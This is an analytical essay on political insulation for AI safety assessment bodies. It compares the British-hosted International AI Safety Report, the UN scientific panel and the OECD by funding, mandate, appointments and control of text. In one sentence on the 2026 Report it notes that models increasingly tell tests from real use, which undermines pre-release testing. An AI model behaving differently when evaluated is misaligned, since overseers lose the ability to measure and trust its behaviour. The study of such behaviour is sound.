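# International organizations as politically insulated homes for AI safety science

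## What political insulation means and which bodies are compared

A scientific assessment is a structured review of existing research, written for policymakers. Governments have commissioned such reviews through international bodies for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that assesses climate science, dates from 1988. Since 2023, governments have begun to do the same for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Part of the appeal is that a body belonging to many governments might keep going when one of them turns against AI safety work, while an office inside one ministry lasts only as long as ministers want it. Whether the body survives depends on its political insulation, meaning the degree to which it can keep working and publishing freely after a government that supports it changes its mind.

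In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on AI safety that Joe Biden had signed in 2023. In February Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its own AI testing institute. By December 2026, however, Britain was pushing on AI safety again. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argued that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, provided it won the support of the United States and China.

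### The three AI bodies

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report ("the Report") at the 2023 summit in Bletchley, England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its secretariat, the permanent staff who organize the work, sits in the UK AI Security Institute. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content.

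The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (Resolution 79/325, 2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the UN panel"). Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write one summary report a year. The panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

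The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich democracies. Its permanent staff study AI policy alongside tax, trade, schooling and many other subjects. It is about six decades older than the Report or the UN panel, and it works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no member objects.

### Reviewing research and testing models

Assessing research and testing AI models are different jobs, and a government can obstruct them in different ways. The UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of a British ministry, does its own testing. In a recent evaluation of leading models' hacking skills, its staff found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A review of existing research can't produce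 such figures, because measuring them requires engineers, computing power and access to the models.

An assessment requires much less because it relies on existing research. The UN General Assembly instructed its panel to synthesize and analyse such research and to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Australia's Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) describes the Report similarly, as a synthesis of evidence that makes no specific policy recommendations. This work needs experts' time, a small secretariat and a literature that is mostly public, so no single government can stop it by closing a laboratory. Its weakness is that assessors can review only what somebody has already measured. If the people doing the measuring lose their budget or access, the assessment will still be published on schedule, but it will contain less evidence.

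### Five channels of influence

A government that has lost enthusiasm for an assessment body can influence it through five channels: funding, mandate, appointments, control of the text, and access to evidence.

International bodies receive money in two main forms. An assessed contribution is a membership fee, set by a formula, that a state is obliged to pay. A voluntary contribution is money that a government, foundation or company chooses to give, often for a named project. A new government inherits the assessed fee and can stop paying it only by leaving the organization or running up arrears, which are assessed contributions due and unpaid. It can end a voluntary contribution by not renewing it.

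Still, the obligation to pay is weakly enforced. The main penalty in the UN Charter is the loss of a General Assembly vote for a member that owes two full years' worth of fees. Voluntary funding is also not always more fragile, since a body with twenty donors may survive the loss of one more easily than a body that draws a fifth of its fees from a single member. The political scientist Johnson, in *The Making of Global Governance*, the opening chapter of a 2014 book, calls withholding American contributions one of Washington's favourite tactics. The tactic is less effective against the IPCC, because two UN agencies supply part of that panel's funds.

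A body's mandate is the decision that creates it, defines what it may do and sets when those terms are reviewed. If the mandate has an expiry date, the body's opponents need only wait for it to lapse. The UN General Assembly, for example, made the continuation of its AI panel's terms subject to a review during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

Governments can also exert influence less visibly, through appointments. Johnson recounts that in 2002 the George W. Bush administration refused to nominate the IPCC's American chair for a second term and sent State Department staff abroad to campaign for an Indian economist, who won.

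Control of the text matters most where governments approve the wording. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments approve the summaries for policymakers of both the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity. The International AI Safety Report has no such step. The advisers whom governments nominated for its *Second Key Update* (2025) gave only technical feedback.

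Access to evidence is the channel that sets AI apart, because private companies hold the most advanced models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British law. Without such powers, even a government that wants the evidence needs the companies' consent to get it.

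### Why political scientists expect some insulation

Most of the theory starts from delegation. In *Delegation under anarchy*, the introduction to a 2006 volume on international organizations, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a principal (here, the member states) to an agent (the organization) that acts on the principal's behalf. They distinguish three things that people often treat as one thing, "independence". Discretion is leeway that the principal deliberately writes into the contract by naming a goal and leaving the method open. Autonomy is the leeway that the agent actually has once the principal has set up monitoring and sanctions. Slack is independent action that the principal does not want.

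Experts can have discretion but little autonomy. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but Hawkins and colleagues judge that they had little autonomy because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results. The contract gives the Report's experts "full discretion" over content, but how much autonomy they have will depend on what the sponsors do when they dislike a finding.

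One reason states give international organizations autonomy is to guard against their own later behavior. *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall's 2017 study of how well international organizations perform, describes a problem of time inconsistency: governments found a body to serve a common interest, but when circumstances change, each is tempted to bend it to a national one. Making the body independent at the outset limits their ability to do this. An AI assessment could face the same problem, since a government may welcome a frank review of risks in general but resent one that embarrasses its own companies.

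Staff are another source of insulation. The UN Secretariat alone employs more than 40,000 people, who have civil-service protections and build long careers in the UN system. Johnson argues that such officials want security, legitimacy and progress on policy. Freedom from interference helps them get all three, so they seek it even when designing new organizations. In a random sample of 180 intergovernmental bodies, Johnson found that international staff had helped to create most of those founded since the 1950s. The bodies they helped to create are less likely than those designed by states alone to give members a veto or other formal controls. Johnson repeats this finding in *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. On that reasoning, the UN panel starts with an advantage over the Report, because the panel sits inside a standing organization,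 whereas governments ordered the Report at a summit.

Interference is also difficult and can harm the state that attempts it. Lall notes that a state that breaks an organization's rules damages its own reputation, and that the damage may spread to other issues. Changing the rules usually requires a supermajority, and a state that leaves loses its say over what the other members do. The American campaign of 2002 took diplomatic effort in the months after the September 11 attacks and achieved very little. The new IPCC chair soon criticized US environmental policy, and the panel continued to publish grim reports.

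### Why they expect limits

The same theory explains why no intergovernmental body is safe from its member states. Under the definition that Hawkins and colleagues use, the principal can always revoke the authority it delegates. States can dissolve an organization they created, or keep it and withhold the resources it needs. No court stops them, and Lall points out that an international body, unlike a domestic agency, has no central authority to enforce its charter against its members.

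Lall also compared organizations' formal autonomy with their autonomy in practice. The study scored 53 organizations on six indicators, which cover who sets the agenda, whether a single member can block a decision, and how much income comes from sources other than states. Each organization received one score based on its formal rules and another for actual practice, based on financial statements and a survey of the organizations' heads. The two scores correlated only weakly (r = 0.35, not statistically significant even at the 10 percent level), and in almost four-fifths of the organizations they differed after rounding. Governments gave higher performance ratings to organizations with more actual autonomy, but the ratings had no reliable link to formal autonomy. These results are a good reason to look beyond an organization's founding documents. They don't forecast how an AI panel would fare,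 because most of the 53 organizations work in fields such as development, humanitarian aid and public health, and the study measured performance, not survival.

According to Lall, actual autonomy was associated with having committed outside partners and doing highly technical work. National officials find it hard to rewrite a programme they don't understand, or to predict whom it will hurt. AI research is technical enough to get this protection, but the protection weakens once a government has capable AI staff of its own.

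Johnson adds that states allow international staff little part in designing bodies that deal with "high politics", the matters that bear directly on states' security or survival. Only about 13 percent of the sampled bodies dealt purely with such matters. This limit may matter more for AI than for most subjects because AI risk is moving toward that category, as the British institute's new name suggests. The General Assembly confined its panel to the non-military domain, which probably makes the panel easier for large states to tolerate but also keeps it from addressing some of the risks they care about most.

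### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

A body can survive a hostile government and still have no effect on anyone. The usual standard for judging scientific advice comes from research on environmental and agricultural policy by Cash, Clark and colleagues, in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002). *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) brought it to a wider audience. Advice is credible when its users think it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is relevant (the researchers' word is "salient") when it bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time. It is legitimate when users regard the process behind it as unbiased and fair to their values and concerns.

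Audiences judge all three for themselves, so a document that satisfies readers in Brussels may not satisfy those in Washington. Each also works as a threshold, and advice that falls short on one tends to go unused however well it does on the others. Cash and colleagues observe that the Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that the parties to the biodiversity treaty were not asking, and the parties largely ignored it. In the IPCC's early years the problem was legitimacy, because participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few scientists and perspectives from their countries.

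Keeping officials away from the drafting protects credibility, but it can reduce relevance, because officials know which decisions are coming, and it can reduce legitimacy among governments that feel shut out. This tension arose in the negotiations over the UN panel. According to Oweke's account for the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a limited channel for governments to give the panel administrative and governance guidance, while richer countries fiercely opposed any opening for government influence. Both sides agreed that the panel should keep its distance from technology companies, but four of its 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology firms.

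## The International AI Safety Report and its UK secretariat

### From Bletchley to the second edition

The Report began as a British initiative. At the Bletchley summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023, governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from the most advanced AI. Britain then commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to produce the Report. The IPCC inspired the Report, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

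The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures, set out plans for two versions of a first report, both for 2024. The interim version came out that May, in time for a summit in Seoul, but the full edition slipped to 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. By the autumn, Bengio's team had decided that the field was changing too quickly for a single annual report, according to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. That first Key Update, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their risks. A second followed in November on safeguards and risk management. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in Delhi, and ran to 220 pages, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the chair.

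In that edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that testing models before release had become less reliable, because more models could now distinguish tests from real use. They also found that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Newer models have since far exceeded that figure. Findings like these go out of date within months. An old edition stays available whatever governments do, but it is soon of little use to a minister, so the Report's political insulation depends mostly on whether somebody will produce the next one.

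### How an edition is made

The 2024 rules give the chair the final decision on the Report's scope, the membership of the writing group, and the content, including its wording. The rules formally covered only the first edition and its interim version, and they called for a review before any further report. The second edition kept the central provision that the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the text.

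Work on the second edition took about a year. Bengio planned it from February to July 2025 with two advisers, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl, of the French research institute Inria, then led the writing. They worked with three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 other contributors. Most of these 33 people work at universities or research nonprofits, and none lists a leading AI developer as an employer. One, Nicole Wheeler, works for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body that funds research.

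The chair appoints 24 senior advisers, who also read the drafts. They disagree about a good deal, and include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about such warnings.

The report goes through two rounds of review. Outside specialists first read early drafts of the parts they know about. The team then sends the assembled draft to the senior advisers, the Expert Advisory Panel, companies and civil society organizations. Reviewers of the 2026 edition included about 30 civil society groups and 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate", but no reviewer can insist on a change.

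### Advice without approval

Governments and international organizations nominate the advisers on the Expert Advisory Panel, and each nation that Britain invited to Bletchley has one seat. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a membership list last updated in July 2025, shows that governments have chosen different kinds of advisers. France nominated its national coordinator for AI, Japan the chief technology officer of Sony, and China a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Australia and the Philippines had not yet nominated anyone.

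Under the 2024 rules, the panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The chair and secretariat try to get its members to agree. If they can't, the chair decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix.

In 2024, Ireland's representative published a brief dissent calling the interim report's general tone "excessively negative", according to Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. The chair kept control of the text. In the IPCC, where 195 governments review the summary line by line, such an objection could have delayed agreement on a sentence.

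Because the panel is restricted to technical feedback, a member state can point out an error or argue that a risk is overstated, but it cannot delete a paragraph. The restriction also means that no government has agreed to the findings, so a minister who dislikes them can freely disown them. Pouget and colleagues thought this acceptable in exchange for a fast technical report, provided that a slower UN process, with governments closely involved, supplied the political commitment.

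The British government went further when it published the first edition, stating that there had been "no industry or government influence over the content". That claim is too strong, because officials and companies commented on drafts and the writers adopted some of their comments. This kind of influence is ordinary and mostly useful, and the rules prohibit only a veto.

Accounts also differ on who wrote the rules. Pouget and colleagues say the British government established them unilaterally. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page that launched the first edition, the chair and the panel agreed to them. Both accounts can be true if Britain drafted the rules and the others accepted them. Either way, the chair's editorial freedom comes from a British document rather than a treaty, and Britain could write a different one for a later edition.

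### What Britain supplies and controls

The secretariat has more influence than its administrative title suggests. Under the 2024 rules, it recruits the writers and advises the chair on whom to choose. It also convenes the advisory panel, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. For the 2026 edition, nine of the 14 secretariat staff came from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila. The institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also supplied one of the report's reviewers, since its chief scientific adviser held the UK's seat on the panel in July 2025.

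The cost of this work is unclear. The British government gave no budget in its rules or in its announcement of the first edition, and the contributor pages and acknowledgements of the second edition name no funder. The British science budget presumably covers staff time at the institute. At least some of the writers are paid. Mila's *Call for applications*, which sought people to draft sections of the first report, offered compensation and co-authorship for one to two weeks of full-time work in March 2024, and barred anyone employed by a commercial company. It did not name the source of the money. The money most likely came from Britain, which commissioned the work, but some of it may have come from Canada.

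The UK's contribution is voluntary, whatever its size. Under the rules, other governments are asked for a nominee but not a fee. A British government that lost interest could stop paying at the end of a budget year without breaking any legally binding agreement.

The mandate is just as informal. Pouget and colleagues describe an initial term of one year. In January 2025 the British government announced that it had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and that Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025. The lack of an expiry date is an advantage, but the arrangement is a promise by one government and does not specify how often the Report should appear.

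Britain also owns the text. The 2026 edition is Crown copyright, and the International AI Safety Report's second Key Update has a number in the science department's research series, DSIT 2025/042. A future minister could refuse to pay for a new edition but could hardly suppress an old one, because Britain publishes the text under its Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and republish it with attribution. The government has also moved the first edition from its own website to a separate one for the Report.

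Control over appointments is spread more widely than funding. Britain chose the chair, the chair chooses the writers and senior advisers, and each nominating government picks its own panel member. The chair is the weak point, because the role has so much authority that a sponsor who wanted a tamer report could simply appoint somebody else when Bengio steps down. Neither the 2024 rules nor the January 2025 announcement provides for anyone but Britain to choose a successor.

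The report's writers work from published sources. Pouget and colleagues counted this among the process's limits, since it had no mechanism for taking in classified or proprietary data. It also means that Britain cannot deprive the writers of evidence by withholding its files, although the published sources they can cite include the host institute's own tests.

### The host's new name and the Report's scope

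The British government renamed the host institute in February 2025, two weeks after the report's first edition. It said then that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. If a host's politics shape a report, the effect should appear in the next edition.

The 2026 edition was narrower. Bengio and colleagues state in a footnote that it does not set out to address bias, environmental impacts, privacy or copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. They confined it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, had summarized the broader 2025 edition by listing environmental damage, copyright infringement and loss of privacy alongside biological attacks.

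The timing fits a political explanation. Planning for the second edition began in the month the institute was renamed, and both the institute and the Report stopped covering bias. In the foreword, Bengio attributes the change to "extensive consultation" without naming those consulted, so an outsider can't tell how much weight the host's views had.

Bengio's stated reason is that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN panel. This explanation has better support, because the idea predates the renaming. In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues recommended a broad UN report on AI and a separate yearly report, led by independent scientists, covering only risks from advanced systems. They feared that one body trying to do both would lose speed and focus. Planning for the second edition began before the General Assembly formally created its panel in August 2025, but by then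 negotiators had been discussing such a panel for more than a year.

The contents of the 2026 edition also suggest that the report has not been narrowed to security. Of its eight sections on particular risks, one covers the labour market and another covers human autonomy, neither of which is a natural subject for a security agency. Loss of control over AI systems, the subject most closely associated with the word "safety", has its own section.

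The renaming may have made the narrower scope more comfortable for the host, but there is no sign that the host imposed that scope. Either way, a government that wants an assessment of algorithmic bias or AI's energy use now has to look elsewhere. The plan works only if the UN panel covers what the Report has dropped.

### The American decision not to back the 2026 edition

The United States had a nominee on the panel for the first edition but not the second. Bengio confirmed the change when the second edition came out. He said American officials gave feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department, which had supplied the nominee, did not answer a request for comment. It is unclear whether officials objected to something in the text or were avoiding international commitments.

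The membership lists suggest that the United States left the panel between November 2025 and February 2026. In July 2025, almost six months into Trump's second term, the panel still included Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer. It still had 30 countries in the second Key Update, in November. By February 2026 it had 29, and the United States was the only country on the July list that had left, while China and the others remained.

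The American government withheld fairly little. It took its name off the list of nominating countries, but panel members do not endorse the findings, so it had no approval to refuse, and it was not supplying the secretariat. The edition appeared about two weeks before the Delhi summit, as planned, and the writers kept all their authority over it. A government can recall its nominee, but it has no such power over a professor or a company that wants to take part. American researchers kept contributing as individuals, including people at Harvard, Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, and Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft.

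Bengio commented mildly on the loss, saying "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The practical effect will probably come after publication. According to the British government's list, panel members are meant to share and promote the findings in their own countries as well as comment on drafts. Without a nominee, nobody inside the American government is responsible for passing the Report on, and most of the leading AI developers are American.

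The episode is weaker evidence of insulation than it looks. The first edition came out nine days after Trump took office, so its writers had done nearly all of the work while Biden was president. The United States has never backed a full edition prepared under the present administration, and the Report has never depended on that administration for anything irreplaceable. The 2026 edition shows that the Report can continue after losing even its most important adviser. It has not yet had to survive the loss of its host, Britain, which would be a harder test.

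### No announced third edition

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public announcement of a third edition, or of a host or funding for one. There also seems to be no public statement on whether Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN panel, would lead it.

The next summit would be the obvious occasion, since the interim report and the first and second editions each came out in time for one. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), Switzerland will hold the summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate. Swiss officials plan a series of preparatory events and list "safe use" among several aims, but their announcement gives the Report no role.

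The series may continue despite the silence so far. The second edition took about a year from the start of planning to publication, so a team aiming for June 2027 would probably already be at work, possibly without having announced it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UK Pledges More Funding to Guard Against AI Risks* (2026) reported in October that the British government also planned to expand its funding for AI safety, citing cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats. The secretariat may not receive any of the increase, because engineers who test models for those threats would have a strong claim on the same money.

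The search for a "long-term international home" has not advanced either. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues named three candidates, each with a drawback. The network of national AI safety institutes was the logical successor, but its own future was uncertain. The OECD had a strong record of similar work, but its membership was rather exclusive. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, was less entangled in geopolitics but had weaker funding. Pouget and colleagues also advised Britain to keep its process going until something else was ready, which is roughly what has happened.

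Moving the Report might also end China's involvement. China, one of the two leading AI powers, nominates a member of the advisory panel, but it belongs neither to the OECD nor to the original network of institutes. A new host would be a sturdier institution, but the Report would lose China unless that host kept a place for non-members.

### Proposals for a lasting summit secretariat

The summits that give the Report its deadlines and much of its audience have no permanent staff. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes three ways to organize them. In the lightest, the host country does nearly everything and consults the previous and next hosts, as in the G20. This is flexible, but records go missing and quality varies from year to year. The most formal option is a secretariat that is independent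 of the host and sits inside an international organization. It would provide more continuity, but it would cost more and give hosts less freedom to shape their own event, which is a large part of why they volunteer.

Velasco and colleagues recommended a version in between, in which a small core team would stay in place from one summit to the next and each host would add its own temporary staff. The past, present and future hosts would work together as a "troika", with each host chosen two years ahead. One track of meetings would bring together a limited group of governments to discuss the governance of advanced AI, with AI companies taking part, possibly as observers. A second, more open track would cover AI's public benefits. Between the yearly summits, ministers and technical staff would hold smaller meetings to follow up on promises.

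Their main worry was political will. They thought the early summits succeeded because heads of government cared about them and could shape them, and that a rigid structure might drive those leaders away. A secretariat can preserve records and keep a timetable, but it has no power to make a reluctant government attend.

Eighteen months later, the same group's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reported that the series had grown and had hosts lined up through 2028, but still ran on informal rules, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. The group again argued for something more durable. Bengio is one of the writers, as are Jonathan Barry and Benjamin Prud'homme, two of the five Mila staff in the Report's secretariat. They have firsthand experience of the problem and an interest in how it is solved.

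A summit secretariat would exist to run meetings, so it would not automatically take over the Report, but it could give the Report a fixed place on the agenda. That would make the Report harder for a host to leave out and easier for Britain to hand over. It would also give more governments a say. The 2025 memo lists the United States among the 16 likely members of the first track, whose committee would set the agenda for advanced AI. Under the British arrangement, the Report lost one name from a list when Washington lost interest. If that committee also took charge of the Report, an American government that disliked the work could remain a member and argue against the next edition.

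## The UN scientific panel: mandate, appointments and first findings

The Report rests on one government's promise, whereas the UN panel rests on a decision of the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its record. US diplomats could have demanded a vote that day, seven months into Trump's second term, but didn't. They demanded one in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members, and lost it by 117 to 2.

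### The resolution clause by clause

The resolution creates both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and others discuss policy. The panel describes the evidence, and governments can use the Dialogue to discuss acting on it.

The UN General Assembly set the members' terms at three years and gave their governments no power to instruct or recall them. The members are UN "experts on mission", a status that comes with a code of conduct. Each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, according to the preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Bengio, a Canadian, and Ressa, a Filipino, at their first meeting on 3 March 2026.

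Besides its annual report, the panel may issue thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary, without anyone's permission. It issued one in September 2026. Briefs are the panel's quickest way to respond to events, but Oweke points out in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

In July the panel reported that AI developers set their own safety thresholds and that no outsider verifies them. Its work must be non-prescriptive, so it can report such findings but can't tell governments to license those developers.

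Once the members are appointed, governments have few ways to intervene. The co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views" and present the annual report at the Dialogue. No clause lets governments amend or approve the report. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the UN has no right to review or approve the findings either.

When nominated, candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and those appointed must continue to do so throughout their term. The Assembly did not specify who checks the disclosures, whether the public may see them, or what happens to a member with a serious conflict of interest.

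No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. The affiliation limit caps each company at two seats but doesn't limit the industry as a whole. Four members work for large American technology firms, and all four are nationals of other countries, since the panel's two Americans both come from universities.

The ban on military subjects appears in the resolution's preamble, before the numbered decisions, but the panel treats it as binding. Its preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons and malicious uses of chemistry and biology that concern the military. The panel may therefore study whether AI would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army do so.

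### What governments bargained over

Negotiators began with a "zero draft" in March 2025. In response, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a council of 40 member states, a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts and four working groups, to combine scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The council would have given governments a permanent place in the structure. The later drafts include no such council, and the changes between them show where negotiators still disagreed.

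| | June 2025 (second revision) | 24 June (third revision) | 17 July (fourth revision) | 26 August (adopted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Limit on members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Nominations by governments | "Due consideration" | "Due consideration" | Not mentioned | "Due consideration" |
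| Updates to the Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |
| Military exclusion | Mentioned only as background | Covers the resolution | Covers the resolution and the panel's activities | Covers the resolution and the panel's activities |
| Review | Panel "shall be reviewed" | Continuation "may be considered and decided" | Same | Nearly the same |

Government nominations were probably the hardest point to settle. The UN General Assembly's July draft dropped them, and the adopted text restored them. That fits Oweke's account of the dispute between developing and richer countries. Under the adopted text, governments can nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General decides whether to use the nominations.

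The limits on membership changed twice. The UN General Assembly draft of 24 June had a limit by nationality, which mostly affects the United States and China because they produce most of the leading models. The adopted text limits membership by both nationality and affiliation, and the affiliation limit mostly affects large companies and universities. According to the preliminary report, American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, but the United States has only two of the 40 seats, the same number as China and Germany.

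Developing countries had sought a channel for guidance but got the conversation with the co-chairs, which has no power to direct anything. Its frequency was raised from once a year to up to twice a year.

The earliest of these drafts called for a "closed list" of 40 names, which presumably meant that governments would have to accept or reject it as a whole. The word "closed" disappeared within weeks, but the Assembly still voted on all 40 names together.

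### A secretariat nobody chose and rules nobody has published

Oweke describes UN agencies fighting over mandates and lobbying governments as donor money shrinks. Member states therefore wanted the UN to handle the panel's logistics and administration but stay out of its substantive decisions. They were unwilling to leave even that work to a single office, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which has its own policy work. The resolution instead calls on the Secretary-General to draw support from across the UN system, including an inter-agency working group on AI.

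Negotiators distrusted ODET and wanted a secretariat drawn from a mixture of agencies. The secretariat does include nine rapporteurs from five other UN bodies, among them UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), but ODET coordinates it. ODET's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, is the coordinator, and eight of its staff handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications.

Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden want a clear firewall between the panel's science and this secretariat. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that transparency can reveal influence, but that limiting it requires structural separation. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. A partial firewall exists, since the three people from the United Nations University who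 help with editing and drafting answer to the panel on content. They must still share what they produce with the rest of the secretariat.

A larger gap is that governments didn't set the panel's rules of procedure. Oweke writes that they couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution out of expediency. In the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, a plenary of member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, report preparation and decision-making. The UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write these rules themselves.

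As of early December 2026, the panel appears not to have published a set of rules. Its members elected co-chairs, formed working groups and approved the preliminary report by "broad consensus", but it isn't publicly known what counts as consensus, how the panel settles a dispute or how a member can record a dissent. The resolution also doesn't provide for replacing a member who resigns. The Report is a far less formal enterprise, but it has more of these procedures in writing, including what happens when an adviser objects.

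Governments have not set rules for the panel, so no government can use such rules to stall a report. But their absence also leaves the panel exposed to complaints. If a government alleges that members suppressed a view or favoured a company, the co-chairs have no public procedure they can cite to show that they handled the matter properly.

### The vote of February 2026

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Three UN bodies, the ITU, UNESCO and ODET, reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN information centre in Washington.

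The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Seventy-two members cast no recorded vote.

Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports three main objections from Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the American mission. Lovelace called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Lovelace also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence to spread "controlled surveillance societies", and called the way the UN had chosen the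 panel "nontransparent". Washington would instead work with like-minded countries, Lovelace said. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that Lovelace also urged the UN to keep to core missions such as peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try "to regulate or stifle" technologies that Lovelace said would decide economic and strategic competition.

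Other governments responded mainly on the question of authority. Spain, which had co-led the negotiations, argued that AI creates an interdependence no state can govern alone. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, called for international frameworks that give those countries a fair part in shaping AI's future. These arguments were unlikely to persuade the United States, because both governments assumed that international governance of AI is desirable, and the United States objected to such governance.

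The resolution doesn't let the panel regulate anything or even recommend a regulation. The Dialogue comes closer to governance, but negotiators weakened that part of the text too. The draft of 24 June provided for a further Assembly resolution on AI governance, the July draft for a negotiated declaration, and the adopted text only for consultations on "common understandings". The American government was objecting to a power that the Assembly hadn't given to either body, although it may have been thinking of what might come later.

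The worry about authoritarian influence has some basis. Two members are Chinese and one is Russian, and a personal promise of independence is harder to keep for someone whose government punishes dissent. The Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a specialist in AI regulation and ethics. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of him, raising a possible conflict of interest. Because the panel works by broad consensus, a few determined members can probably keep a sentence out of a report, although three people out of 40 can't dictate the whole text.

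The complaint about selection is the hardest to dismiss. The UN published its criteria, the number of applicants and the names of the agencies that reviewed them. It did not explain in its FAQ how those agencies narrowed 2,600 applicants to 40, or how much a government's nomination counted. One of the three reviewers, ODET, also runs the secretariat. Britain, which voted for the list, warned that trust in the panel's independence and rigour would be essential if governments were to use its reports.

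The American vote did not change the panel's membership, and both American members, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired professor at the University of Colorado, kept their seats. The United States also took part in the first Dialogue, in Geneva that July. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, reported that a White House science adviser spoke there in favour of AI adoption and economic growth.

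### The preliminary report

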